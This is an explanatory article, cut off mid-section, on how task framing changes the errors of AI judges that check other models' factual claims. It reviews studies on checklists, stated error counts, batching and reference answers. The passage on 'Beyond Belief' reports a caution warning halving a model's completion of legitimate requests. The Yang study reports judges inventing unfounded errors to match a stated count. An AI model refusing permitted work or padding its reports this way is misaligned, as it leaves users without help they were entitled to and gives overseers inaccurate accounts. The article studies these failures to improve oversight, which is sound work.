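# How task framing changes the errors of AI judges that check factual claims

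## What is an AI judge's error profile, and how can the task change it?

Language models write summaries, answers and reports faster than people can check them, and some of what they write is false. Developers and researchers therefore give much of the checking to other language models. An AI judge is a language model asked to decide whether claims are true, or whether a source supports them. An author model writes a text, and the judge compares the claims in it with evidence, such as a source document, a reference answer or search results. A person or program then uses the verdicts, for instance to correct the text, hold it back or publish a score for the author model.

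*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) describes one such arrangement, in which a judge checks whether the contracts, regulations and technical standards cited in an answer are still in force before the answer reaches the user. Judges also matter for scalable oversight, the methods for supervising AI output that people cannot fully check themselves.

An AI judge's error profile is the kinds of mistakes it makes and how often it makes each one. Task framing is what the judge has to do and return, with the model, the text and the evidence held fixed. The same model can make different mistakes under a different framing, so an error profile describes a model and a task together. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) makes this point from a small experiment in which two judges chose the better of two answers to ten questions. A second prompt template, meant to be equivalent,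 reversed the majority choice in 5 of 20 cases. The judges were choosing preferred answers, not checking facts, and the second template also added step-by-step instructions, so more than the wording changed.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose an author model has written 1,000 claims, 50 of them false. A judge reads them all, and each claim falls into one of four cells.

| | Claim is false or unsupported (50) | Claim is sound (950) |
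|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags it** | 40 caught errors | 95 false alarms |
| **Judge passes it** | 10 false acceptances | 855 correct passes |

A false acceptance is a false or unsupported claim that the judge passes. A false alarm is a sound claim that it flags. Recall is the share of false or unsupported claims that the judge flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound claims that it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%.

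Plain accuracy is misleading when errors are rare. This judge gets 895 claims right, but a program that passed every claim without reading it would get 950 right. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on faulty claims and the accuracy on sound ones. The judge scores (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85, while the program scores 0.5, the same as chance.

Many studies instead report F1, a score that combines precision and recall. It has the opposite weakness, because a judge that flags too much can still score well. On a test set in which half the items are faulty, flagging every item gives an F1 of two thirds. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested 15 models on medical notes, some of which contained an altered sentence. In 178 of 240 runs, F1 was above 0.5 while balanced accuracy was no higher than 0.6.

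Papers differ in what they mean by "false positive". If "positive" means that the claim is supported, a false positive is a false acceptance. If it means that the text contains an error, a false positive is a false alarm.

### Discrimination and threshold

A judge's recall can rise because the judge has become better at telling false claims from sound ones, or because it flags more claims of both kinds. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates these two causes. It treats each claim as producing some amount of doubt in the judge. False claims produce more doubt on average, but some sound claims produce more than some false ones. The judge flags a claim when the doubt reaches a certain level, called the threshold.

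Write H for recall and F for the false-alarm rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

d' ("d-prime") measures discrimination as the distance between the judge's average doubt about false claims and its average doubt about sound ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. A positive c means the judge is reluctant to flag claims, and a negative c means it flags them readily. Psychologists call a high criterion "conservative", which is confusing here because a judge that is conservative about reporting errors is lenient towards the text.

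Now compare the judge from the table with a stricter one, on the same 1,000 claims.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (H) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Discrimination (d') | 2.12 | 2.11 |
| Threshold (c) | +0.22 | −0.59 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Claims flagged | 135 | about 350 |
| Precision | 30% | 14% |
| False claims passed | 10 | 2 or 3 |

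The two judges are about equally good at telling false claims from sound ones. Recall alone would show a gain of 15 points but not the rise in false alarms from 95 to 304. Which judge is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A hospital checking drug doses might gladly review 350 flags to catch seven more false claims. A program that deletes whatever the judge flags would wrongly delete many sound claims with the strict setting.

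Precision also depends on how common errors are. If half of the 1,000 claims were false, the same judges would reach 89% and 75% precision. Often about half the items in a test set are faulty, so a judge's precision there can be far higher than when a user has it check a mostly accurate author model.

The formulas assume normal curves with equal spread. Researchers also have to adjust any rate of exactly 0 or 1, because it has no finite z-value. As the table shows, balanced accuracy changes somewhat with the threshold even when d' stays the same.

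### Threshold shifts in practice

Shifts of this kind are easy to produce by accident. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, studied judges of step-by-step solutions to maths problems. They changed only the conversation before the checking task. In one condition, the judge had already checked and repaired a different solution; in another, it had done unrelated work of the same length. They tested three open-weight models with five wordings each, and the earlier repair lowered false alarms in all 15 combinations.

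That alone does not show that the judge improved, because it covers only half of the data. Compared with no earlier conversation, the criterion moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations, and the shift remained significant after correction for multiple tests in 13. No change in d' remained significant, but the test for d' was only half as sensitive, so it may have missed a small gain in discrimination. Balanced accuracy still rose. One of the models, Ministral-3-14B, initially flagged 69% of the correct solutions, so a more lenient threshold was an improvement.

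Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, varied the instructions given to ten reasoning models. The models marked answers to 600 hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the true answer provided. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and barely depended on the prompt, but the prompt changed which kind of mistake the judges made. With a minimal prompt, 81% of the mistakes were false acceptances, meaning wrong answers marked as correct. With long instructions and worked examples, 52% were. The exact percentages are uncertain because an average judge made only about 20 mistakes, and most of the labels used to score the judges came from near-unanimous votes of the judges themselves. The shift away from false acceptances is more trustworthy, since it held for nine of the ten models.

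*SLMJury* (2026) reports that when its three best small judges made a mistake, 60–65% of the time it was accepting a wrong answer. This share is also harder to interpret than the rate at which the judges accepted wrong answers, because it depends partly on how many of the answers they judged were wrong.

Some interventions change both discrimination and threshold. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) reports that temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, had this effect in models answering factual questions, although it had seemed a plausible way to change the threshold alone.

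Making a model more cautious can also make it much less useful. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models false notices and matching genuine ones, along with simulated tools for acting on them. A simple warning cut Gemini-3.6-Flash's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but also cut its completion of legitimate requests from 89% to 48%. The experiment measured actions, not verdicts on another model's claims, but adding "be careful" to a judge's prompt carries the same risk.

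### Similar scores, different judges

In *Verify with Caution* (2025), Godbole and Jia showed that a leaderboard can leave out a lot about how judges perform. They re-tested five attribution evaluators, which are judges that decide whether a document fully supports a claim, on a benchmark that pools 11 human-labelled datasets. The two strongest, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and the small specialised model Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, both had an average balanced accuracy of about 77%.

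On ExpertQA, one of the datasets, GPT-4 Turbo scored 61% and the Bespoke model 60%. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 46.9% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 31.5% of the supported ones. Bespoke did nearly the reverse, accepting 33.2% and wrongly flagging 46.8%. By the formulas above, d' is 0.56 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.51 for Bespoke, both weak, and c is +0.20 and −0.18. The two models also often disagreed about individual claims. On 5 of 14 datasets (the researchers split one of the 11 into four), fewer than half of the claims that either model flagged were flagged by both.

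Differences like these change what people conclude about author models. On a set of dialogue summaries, human annotators found 19.2% of one system's claims unsupported. GPT-4 Turbo's estimate was 6.3% and MiniCheck-RoBERTa's was 31.4%, although both evaluators had a balanced accuracy of about 69% on that dataset. Tuning for balanced accuracy did not fix this. When Godbole and Jia adjusted the Bespoke model's threshold on one set of answers to make its error estimates match human labels, its average misestimate for other systems fell from 14.4 percentage points to 3.4. When they adjusted it to maximise balanced accuracy, the misestimate rose to 20.2.

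The five evaluators are different models, so this study cannot isolate the effect of framing. Its results still mean that a comparison of framings has to report both error rates, because a single score can stay level while the judge's behaviour changes a lot.

### Mistakes that two rates leave out

Even together, the two rates don't show whether a judge flagged a text for the right reason. Shah and colleagues tested for this with answers that cited internet technical standards, some of which had been replaced by newer ones. They counted a catch only if the judge said that the cited standard had been replaced. Counting any objection instead made almost no difference on the faulty answers, where Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 43 of 48 either way, but it made a large difference on the sound ones. Gemini objected to 22 of the 48 answers that cited the current standard, but never said that the standard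 was out of date. Its false-alarm rate was therefore 46% if any objection counts and 0% if only that objection counts.

A judge can also find the altered sentence without being able to tell which version is wrong. In the medical notes, Zhang and Beheshti looked at pairs in which a model had flagged both the faulty note and its corrected version. On one test set, the models had cited the altered sentence of the faulty note in about 70% of these pairs. All 15 models were open-weight and had at most 70 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini, run for comparison, separated the pairs much better. Judges also located errors well in answers based on retrieved documents. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reports that when they flagged an error, the passage they cited was among the known altered ones 94–98.5% of the time.

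Omissions are even harder to count, because the four-cell table has no cell for something the text should have said but didn't. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compares faulty AI-written clinical notes with clean versions. Across eight judge designs, scores for telling the two apart ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the fault was added or altered content, but from 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. A score of 0.50 is no better than chance.

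A pipeline can also add errors when it combines mostly accurate verdicts on single claims into one verdict on a whole text. A common rule is that a text passes only if every claim in it passes. If a text has ten sound claims and a judge's mistakes are independent, the lenient judge, with its false-alarm rate of 10%, has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of raising at least one false alarm. For the strict judge, the chance is 98%. Godbole and Jia's dialogue summaries show errors growing in this way, in both directions. By the human labels, 49% of the summaries from the system mentioned above contained an unsupported claim, compared with 19% by GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts and 79% by MiniCheck-RoBERTa's.

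### When the labels are wrong

All of these measures depend on knowing which claims are false. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked the labels of 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Four language models judged every example. Where at least one disagreed with the human label, other models reviewed the reasoning, and people then read the 344 examples that remained after this review. They found 117 mislabelled and 159 ambiguous examples, together about 16% of the collection. The model was clearly at fault in only the other 68.

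Cleaning the data moved MiniCheck, a small specialised judge, from second place to fifth in the rankings. The number of examples labelled unsupported fell from 869 to 693, while the number labelled supported rose from 872 to 897. Much of the noise was therefore in the examples labelled unsupported, where it makes a judge look too lenient.

The researchers warn against applying the 16% to the full benchmarks, because they had filtered out many unverifiable statements and balanced the labels, and nobody read the examples on which the models and the labels agreed. Still, a framing that improves a judge's score by two or three points on such data may only have brought its answers closer to the annotators' habits on doubtful cases.

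### One paragraph under different tasks

An invented example shows what changing the task involves. Suppose the source reads:

> The Harwick footbridge opened on 14 May 2019. It cost £4.2 million, of which the county paid half. In 2022 engineers found a cracked bearing and closed the bridge for six weeks.

The author model summarises it like this:

> The Harwick footbridge opened in spring 2019. It cost £2.4 million, half of it from the county. The bridge closed for six weeks in 2022.

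The cost is wrong, "spring 2019" is a fair paraphrase, and the cracked bearing has disappeared.

Under enumeration, the judge must find and list the errors in the summary. It chooses where to look and when to stop, so if the bridge's cost is not on its list, nobody can tell whether it considered the cost. Under per-item verification, the judge receives a stated claim, such as "The bridge cost £2.4 million", and must give a verdict on it. It can no longer skip the cost, but it must also rule on "spring 2019", which a strict judge may flag because the source gives an exact date.

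**Extracting evidence or comparing directly.** In direct comparison, the judge gets the claim and source together and decides whether they agree. It can miss the difference between £2.4 million and £4.2 million because the figures look alike and the words around them match. In evidence extraction, the judge copies the cost from the source before comparing it with the claim. This should reduce errors from careless reading, but if the judge copies the wrong passage, it will base its verdict on the wrong evidence.

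**Judging the whole or the parts.** A holistic judge gives one verdict on the whole summary. Decomposed judging starts with claim extraction, which splits the summary into separate claims, and how it is split can change the answer. One split produces "The county paid half of the cost", which is true, while another produces "The county paid half of £2.4 million", which is false. Neither list includes a claim about the bearing, so a judge that checks only the listed claims cannot report that the summary omits it.

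Real pipelines often change several of these things at once, for example by splitting a text into claims and extracting evidence for each. To find out which choice altered the judge's errors, an experiment has to vary one choice and hold the rest fixed. It also needs clean controls, which are sound items matched to the faulty ones, because without them it can't distinguish a better judge from a stricter one.

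## What changes when a judge checks given items instead of listing errors?

A judge asked to list the errors in a text must search for suspicious claims, decide whether each one is a real error, and decide when to stop. It may notice a wrong figure and dismiss it, stop at three errors when there are five, or keep adding to the list after it has found all the real errors.

A judge that checks given items only has to give a verdict on each one, because a person or another program has already drawn up the list. The judge does not examine errors that are not on the list.

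The list can also contain kinds of error instead of claims, such as "wrong dates" and "wrong amounts". This checklist specifies what to look for but not where, so the judge still has to do some searching. The most careful experiments compare an open request to find errors with a checklist, or vary a hint about the number of errors. They use grammar, trading code and reasoning about images, so their results may not carry over to factual claims.

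### How many errors should the judge list?

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, used grammar errors to study how models decide when to stop listing errors. The test set, ErrorBench, has 123 four-sentence passages from essays by learners of English. A human annotator had marked three to seven errors in each. Yang asked six models to list every error and then give the total, using five versions of the request. One asked whether the text had any grammatical errors, and another stated that it had some. The other three stated an exact number: the annotator's count, two more, or two fewer.

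The table shows how many more errors the models listed, on average, than the annotator had marked.

| Model | No number | "Contains errors" | True count | Two too many | Two too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +2.0 | −1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +2.7 | 0.0 | +1.9 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | +2.1 | 0.0 | +2.0 | −1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 | 0.0 | +2.0 | −1.6 |
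| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.3 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | −2.7 | −2.8 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The annotator had marked about five errors per passage. When the models weren't told how many errors to find, GPT-5.4 listed about 12 and Gemini 3.1 Pro listed about two. Some of GPT-5.4's extra flags may be valid, because only one annotator marked the errors and another might have marked more. Telling the models that the text contained errors made little difference.

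The stated error count had a large effect on the GPT and Claude models. Between the lowest and highest stated counts, which were four errors apart, their totals changed by 3.28 to 3.74 errors. The Gemini models' totals changed by only 0.14 to 0.21. However, the Gemini models listed too few errors under every prompt, so Yang could not tell whether they were less susceptible to the stated count or just rarely listed many errors.

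A model may invent errors to reach the stated number. In one passage with four marked errors, GPT-4o found only "theirselves" when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt said there were six, GPT-4o listed "theirselves" again and added five complaints that Yang judged unfounded, four about spaces before punctuation marks and one about an article. It still missed the other three real errors. In another passage with four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 11 when given no number, but only two when the stated number was two.

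This matters for evaluations that score a judge on how many errors it reports. Under Yang's Count-F1, for example, a model that lists four errors in a passage with four gets full marks even if it lists the wrong ones. For 83 of the passages, Yang also had the models write corrected versions and compared their edits with those of two annotators. Stating the true count in the prompt raised Count-F1 by 0.22 on average, but the score for the edits by only 0.04. Most of the apparent improvement came from models repeating the number they were given.

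The stated number of errors also seems to act partly as a confidence threshold. Yang ran a looser location test on all 123 passages, requiring only that a model's description overlap with a marked error. All six models scored highest when the stated number was too low. The score weights precision more than recall, so this result would be expected if models with a smaller quota drop their most doubtful flags first.

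Such hints occur in practice. Yang's example is MEDIQA-CORR 2024, a contest in correcting clinical notes, where the prompt for the GPT-4 baseline stated that each note had one error or none. A pipeline that copied one judge's error count into the next judge's prompt would give a similar hint.

### Naming the errors to look for

A backtest tests a trading strategy on past market data. It can make a worthless strategy look profitable, for instance if the code uses prices that a trader could not yet have known. Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, built 48 flawed backtests, six for each of eight kinds of flaw. Each had a clean control with the same strategy, dates and coding style, which differed in one detail of the method. Every item was written both as code and as a prose description.

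The researchers compared an open prompt, which did not mention the kinds of flaw, with one that named all eight. A further prompt named them and added a warning that clean items were common. These are the results for their main model, DeepSeek V4 Flash:

| Prompt | Material | Recall | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Code | 72.9% | 93.8% | 0.40 |
| Flaws named | Code | 100% | 20.8% | 0.90 |
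| Flaws named, clean warning | Code | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Open | Prose | 81.2% | 37.5% | 0.72 |
| Flaws named | Prose | 100% | 2.1% | 0.99 |
| Flaws named, clean warning | Prose | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

With the open prompt, the model did worse than chance on code. It flagged 45 of the 48 clean items and caught 35 of the 48 flawed ones. The scoring may account for part of this, because the scorer uses a table of accepted names for each flaw and could have marked an answer wrong for describing the right flaw in unusual words.

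Naming the flaws raised recall and cut false alarms, so the model had become better at telling flawed backtests from clean ones. A change of threshold alone would have raised both rates or lowered both.

The effect of the warning is harder to interpret. False alarms on code fell from 20.8% to zero while recall stayed at 100%, which could reflect either better discrimination or a higher threshold for flagging items. A judge with a d' of 4.6, which is very good, would catch practically every flawed item at a false-alarm rate of 21%. If its threshold rose until the false-alarm rate was 1%, it would still catch about 99%, or 47 or 48 out of 48. Once the prompt named the flaws, they were so easy for DeepSeek to detect that the test had no room to show a drop in recall. The same warning might cause misses if the errors were subtler. The warning was also true, since half of the items were clean.

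The judge raised no false alarms on the 48 clean items, but with so few items, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends up to 7.4%. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, that rate would produce about 70 false alarms, more than the 50 real errors.

Many of the false alarms flagged precautions that a careful researcher would take, such as realistic trading costs, which the clean controls included. In one case, a model flagged unrealistic costs and cited the line that set them properly. Filtering by confidence would not have removed these mistakes. The models reported more than 85% confidence in some of their judgements of clean items, and 35% of those judgements were false alarms.

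The misses with the open prompt were also concentrated in certain kinds of flaw. On code, DeepSeek found all six examples of each of three well-known flaws: using information from the future, leaving out companies that failed, and trying many strategies on the same data. It found only two of the six strategies that fitted one kind of market too closely, and one of the six cases where the data preparation used the whole period, including the part reserved for testing. In prose, it missed all six of the data-preparation cases. The model caught 12 of the 16 obvious flaws and 12 of the 16 subtle ones on code, so difficulty doesn't explain the pattern. It caught all 48 when given the names of the flaws, so it could evidently recognise the ones it had missed but had not checked for them.

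That success depends on a prompt that named exactly the eight kinds of flaw the researchers had planted. The experiment therefore can't show how a judge treats an error missing from its checklist.

The prompt with the warning did not work equally well for other models. On code, GPT-4o mini caught every flawed item but still flagged 38 of the 48 clean ones. GPT-4.1 mini also caught every flawed item and flagged eight clean ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite flagged no clean items but missed six flawed ones. Recall alone would not distinguish DeepSeek from the two GPT models, because all three caught every flawed item.

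Ulesov and colleagues also changed the role the prompt assigned DeepSeek, while keeping the list and the warning. On code, it raised no false alarms as an "auditor", one as a "quant reviewer", five as a "skeptical reviewer" and six as a "risk manager". As a "risk manager" it also missed two flawed items. The numbers are small and recall was already at its maximum, but there is no evidence here that a suspicious persona makes a better judge.

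*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) also found, on very different material, that naming an error helps when the judge would not otherwise look for it. The study used AI-written explanations of moral judgements about pictures, with a necessary step removed from some and a contradiction or invented detail added to others. It compared a generic prompt, a prompt with a taxonomy of errors, and a prompt aimed at omissions. The choice of prompt greatly affected how often models caught omissions, but had little effect on how often they caught contradictions and inventions. The last two columns are calculated from the reported rates.

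| Prompt | Omissions caught | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 31% | 20% | 0.35 | +0.67 |
| Taxonomy | 79% | 20% | 1.65 | +0.02 |
| Aimed at omissions | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |

The taxonomy more than doubled the share of omissions the models caught, without adding false alarms, so it made them better at telling incomplete explanations from complete ones. With the prompt aimed at omissions, the models caught a few more but also reported a missing step in half of the complete explanations. Compared with the taxonomy, that prompt mostly lowered their threshold for reporting an omission.

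Running a check several times is a poor substitute for naming the error. In a separate test with five calls per item, Park and colleagues found that models caught every contradiction in all five calls, but caught only 42% of the omissions in one or more calls.

### Searching a long document

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Typically, a number in the abstract no longer matched the results. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, caught 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review. They caught 22.2% when Alharbi added an instruction to check the abstract's numbers against the results and tables, and the claims about figures against the figures.

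A review got credit for catching an error only if it identified where the error was and what was wrong, so vague complaints could not have raised the score. But Alharbi used the checking instruction only on papers with planted errors, so its effect on false alarms is unknown. The experiment also compares checking with ordinary reviewing, which has other purposes, such as weighing a paper's strengths and giving it a score. Even with the checking instruction, the reviews missed 78% of the errors.

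The models also caught some kinds of error more often than others. With the ordinary request, Pixtral-Large caught about 70% of the invalid statistical claims, while Qwen caught between 17% and 28%. Neither caught any case in which Alharbi had reversed the direction of a trend.

A more thorough search can help stronger models as well. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields and compared several ways of finding them. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors when a single prompt asked for every issue in the paper. It caught 71.6% with OpenAIReview, an open-source system that goes through the paper one passage at a time with a fixed list of checks and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims. All six models caught more errors with OpenAIReview, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved the most, from 31.0% to 55.8%.

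The checklist may not account for all of the improvement, because OpenAIReview also splits up the paper and adds the summary. GPT-5.5 gained 16 to 18 points on false claims and flawed experiments, but less than two points on small changes to formulas. The researchers think the summary helps with errors that depend on distant parts of a paper.

Limiting the length of the list had the opposite effect. Two other systems return only the 5 to 10 comments they rank as most important. One, called "coarse", caught 20.7% of the errors with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fewer than the single prompt did with the same model. Reviewer3, a commercial system, caught 26.5% with an undisclosed model. A short list may be more useful to an author, but a planted error left off the list counts as a miss.

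Nguyen and colleagues did not measure precision in this test, so the longer lists may also contain more false alarms. A public version of OpenAIReview, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, provides some indirect evidence. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283, and a language model classed 109 of the disliked comments as false alarms. But users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, and those comments may not be typical.

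A judge can also find an error and then fail to report it. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) presents an AI reviewer that logs claims, open questions and findings as it reads, then bases its review on the log. Its reviews of 115 papers, each with one planted logical error, mentioned 27% of the errors, compared with 21% for the best of the other systems tested. Some of the errors missing from its reviews were in its log. Recall measured on a finished list therefore doesn't distinguish errors the judge overlooked from errors it found but left out.

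### Listing first, then checking

A pipeline can list possible errors, then filter the list by checking each item. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on published AI papers. One call to GPT-5 listed objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations and broken proofs. Another call checked each item and removed those it classified as false alarms.

To measure precision, the researchers examined all 316 remaining flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). Each paper had at least one flag the checker had marked as potentially serious, so the figure may not hold for an average paper. To measure recall, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found an average of 60.0% of these errors over three runs. It did best on formulas (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%).

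A filter of this kind can raise precision but not recall, because it can't add errors that are missing from the original list. It may even lower recall by removing real errors. The published figures cover the two calls together, so we can't tell from them how many false alarms or real errors the filter removed.

### What is known about factual claims

None of these experiments compares the two tasks on factual claims using the same evidence. That would require the same judge to read the same text and sources twice, once to list the errors and once to check each claim. Two medical studies are closer in subject, but each covers only one of the tasks.

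In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a judge checked claims about heart disease one at a time. Experts then reviewed 100 of the claims it had accepted and found that five were wrong. After adjusting for how the sample was chosen, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%). This is not the judge's false-acceptance rate, which also depends on how many wrong claims it rejected.

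All five wrongly accepted claims were close to correct. Two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170, and another claim listed a Class IIa recommendation as Class I. None of the accepted claims contained invented medical content. A second judge had rejected three of the five and marked another as unverifiable. Accepted claims that the second judge disputed were wrong 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% for randomly chosen ones, so disagreement between judges was a good way to choose which claims a person should check.

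In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students and AI researchers read chatbot answers to medical questions section by section and mark factual errors. GPT-5 then looked for errors in the same answers. Where the readers disagreed with one another or with GPT-5, medical experts and fact-checkers gave a further opinion.

An individual reader found 21% of the faulty sections and GPT-5 found 71%, according to the medical experts' decisions. According to the fact-checkers' decisions, the figures were 20% and 80%. GPT-5's precision was 90% under both sets of decisions. If the only labels had been those on which all the first readers agreed, its precision would have been 2%, and nearly all its flags would have counted as false alarms, because those readers unanimously found an error in only six sections.

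GPT-5's recall is probably overstated, because the later reviewers looked mainly at sections that a reader or GPT-5 had already flagged. An error that everyone missed would usually not count against GPT-5. The reviewers also read GPT-5's comments before their final decision, and some experts then reported errors they had first missed. Cecil and Freedman warn that a convincing but wrong comment could have swayed them. Fresh runs of GPT-5 scored lower but still found far more errors than an individual reader.

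The study compares people with a model, so it can't show whether GPT-5 would have done better with a list of claims. It does show that a judge listing errors can flag anything in a text, including real errors that the annotators missed. Those will count as false alarms unless someone checks them. Per-item verification is easier to score because annotators can label each claim before the judge sees it. A single round of labels could therefore unfairly favour per-item verification when the two methods are compared.

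### One claim per call, or many?

A program can send a list of claims to the judge one at a time or all together. Sending them together is cheaper because the judge reads the instructions and the source only once. It also seems safe if one looks only at average accuracy. In a tweet-labelling test reported in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026), six of eight models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy when the number of tweets per prompt rose from one to 100. But *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) found that accuracy drops sharply once a batch becomes too large for the model.

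Many individual verdicts can change even when average accuracy barely does. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on three tasks with 2,000 items each. The models judged whether online comments were harmful, graded students' short answers against a reference answer, and guessed the star ratings of reviews. They judged every item both alone and in random batches of 25.

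Putting an item in a different random batch changed 11–22% of the verdicts on comments and student answers, while trivial prompt changes, such as rewording the instruction, changed at most 8.4%. One model marked a correct student answer as correct when it was alone and in one batch, but as partly correct in two other batches. Yet batching changed AUROC, a measure of discrimination that doesn't depend on the threshold, by only −0.033 to +0.010.

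These results are compatible because many items lie close to the threshold, where a small push is enough to change the verdict. Suppose that the batch accounts for a share D of the variance in the judge's scores, and that the threshold is in the middle of the scores. If the scores follow a normal curve and D is small, the share of verdicts that differ between two batches is about:

√(2D) / π

When D is 1%, about 4.5% of verdicts change. When D is 10%, about 14% do.

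Batching can also shift the judge's threshold. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it judged them one at a time, but only 31% in batches, although its AUROC rose slightly. Other models shifted less or not at all. Larger models were more consistent, but changing the batch still changed 6–15% of their verdicts on comments and student answers. It changed less than 4% on star ratings, which were easy for the models.

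Repeating the check removes only part of the problem. When Xie and Alanwar had the models judge each batch in nine different orders and took the majority verdict, more than half of the changes remained. Both the other items in the batch and the model's own earlier verdicts affected the result.

When a judge checks several claims in one call, its mistakes may also go in the same direction. In *Organizing LLM Inference for Aggregate Predictions from Behavioral Data* (2026), models estimated probabilities for 80 customer sessions per product. The correlation among a product's estimates was 0.011–0.021 when each session had its own call, and 0.035–0.114 when all 80 shared one. If the same holds for fact-checking, a judge that checks a whole report in one call could be too lenient or too strict throughout. The earlier calculation for a text with ten sound claims assumed independent mistakes, which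 is less plausible when all the claims share a call.

A long checklist of error types carries a separate risk because it asks the judge many questions about each item. In tests with tweets, accuracy fell as the number of questions per tweet rose. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* attributes this to the number of questions rather than the prompt's length, because adding filler text of the same length did not cause the same loss.

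There is little evidence on how batching affects judgments of factual claims. In *Fact or Fiction?*, Opsahl (2024) gave GPT-4o 100 claims in groups of 25, 50 or 100, with no evidence to check them against, and did not test one claim per call. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time and caching the shared part of the prompt so that the model doesn't reprocess it for every call. They also recommend reporting how often batched verdicts match single-item verdicts.

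## Does the wording of the question change what a judge accepts?

Suppose the article about the Harwick footbridge says the bridge cost £4.2 million, but it really cost £4.5 million. A judge asked whether the article supports each claim should pass "The bridge cost £4.2 million" and flag "The bridge cost £4.5 million". A judge asked whether each claim is true should do the reverse, if it can find out the real cost.

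An editor who wants to know whether a summary is faithful needs the first question, and a reader who will act on the summary needs the second. Errors can arise when a pipeline uses the judge's verdict on one question as an answer to the other. The judge itself can also make a mistake by answering a different question from the one it was given.

### When the judge answers a different question

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges mark answers against the reference they are given. For each quiz question, the researchers replaced the correct reference answer with a wrong one and prepared two candidate answers, one matching each reference. A judge that follows instructions should accept the candidate that matches the reference in its prompt. A judge that guesses would be right half the time.

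On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with randomly swapped ones. Across the 13 judges tested, the drop was steepest when the candidate answer matched the swapped reference, so the judge should have accepted it. Some of these references were absurd, because a random swap can insert the name of someone with no connection to the question. But GPT-4o's accuracy also fell with plausible wrong references, from 99.1% to 77.1%.

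The judges could follow the procedure, since accuracy hardly changed when the swapped reference agreed with the judge's own answer to the question. Step-by-step reasoning prompts, worked examples and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem, but the choice of model made a large difference. On the random swaps, GPT-5 lost 2.3 points, Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 and the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 13.8. *Task Matters* (2025) also reports that GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge when it had a gold answer to compare with.

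An instruction did help in a related task. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open-weight models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes, but the models often checked whether X was true instead. With false claims and verbs such as "believe" and "think", they were right 48.3% of the time. Telling them not to fact-check raised accuracy to 80.7%, and telling them to fact-check lowered it to 37.2%. This task is much simpler than judging a text against a source, so the same instruction may help a judge less.

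### Changing the question and the evidence together

In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) varied both the question and the evidence. The answers came from AI research assistants that searched a historical archive with a tool whose output left out important limits. For example, the tool reported "Found 20 document(s)" for the year 1920 when it had fetched only the first 20 of 4,772 matching documents. An assistant could then wrongly tell the user that the archive held 20 documents from that year.

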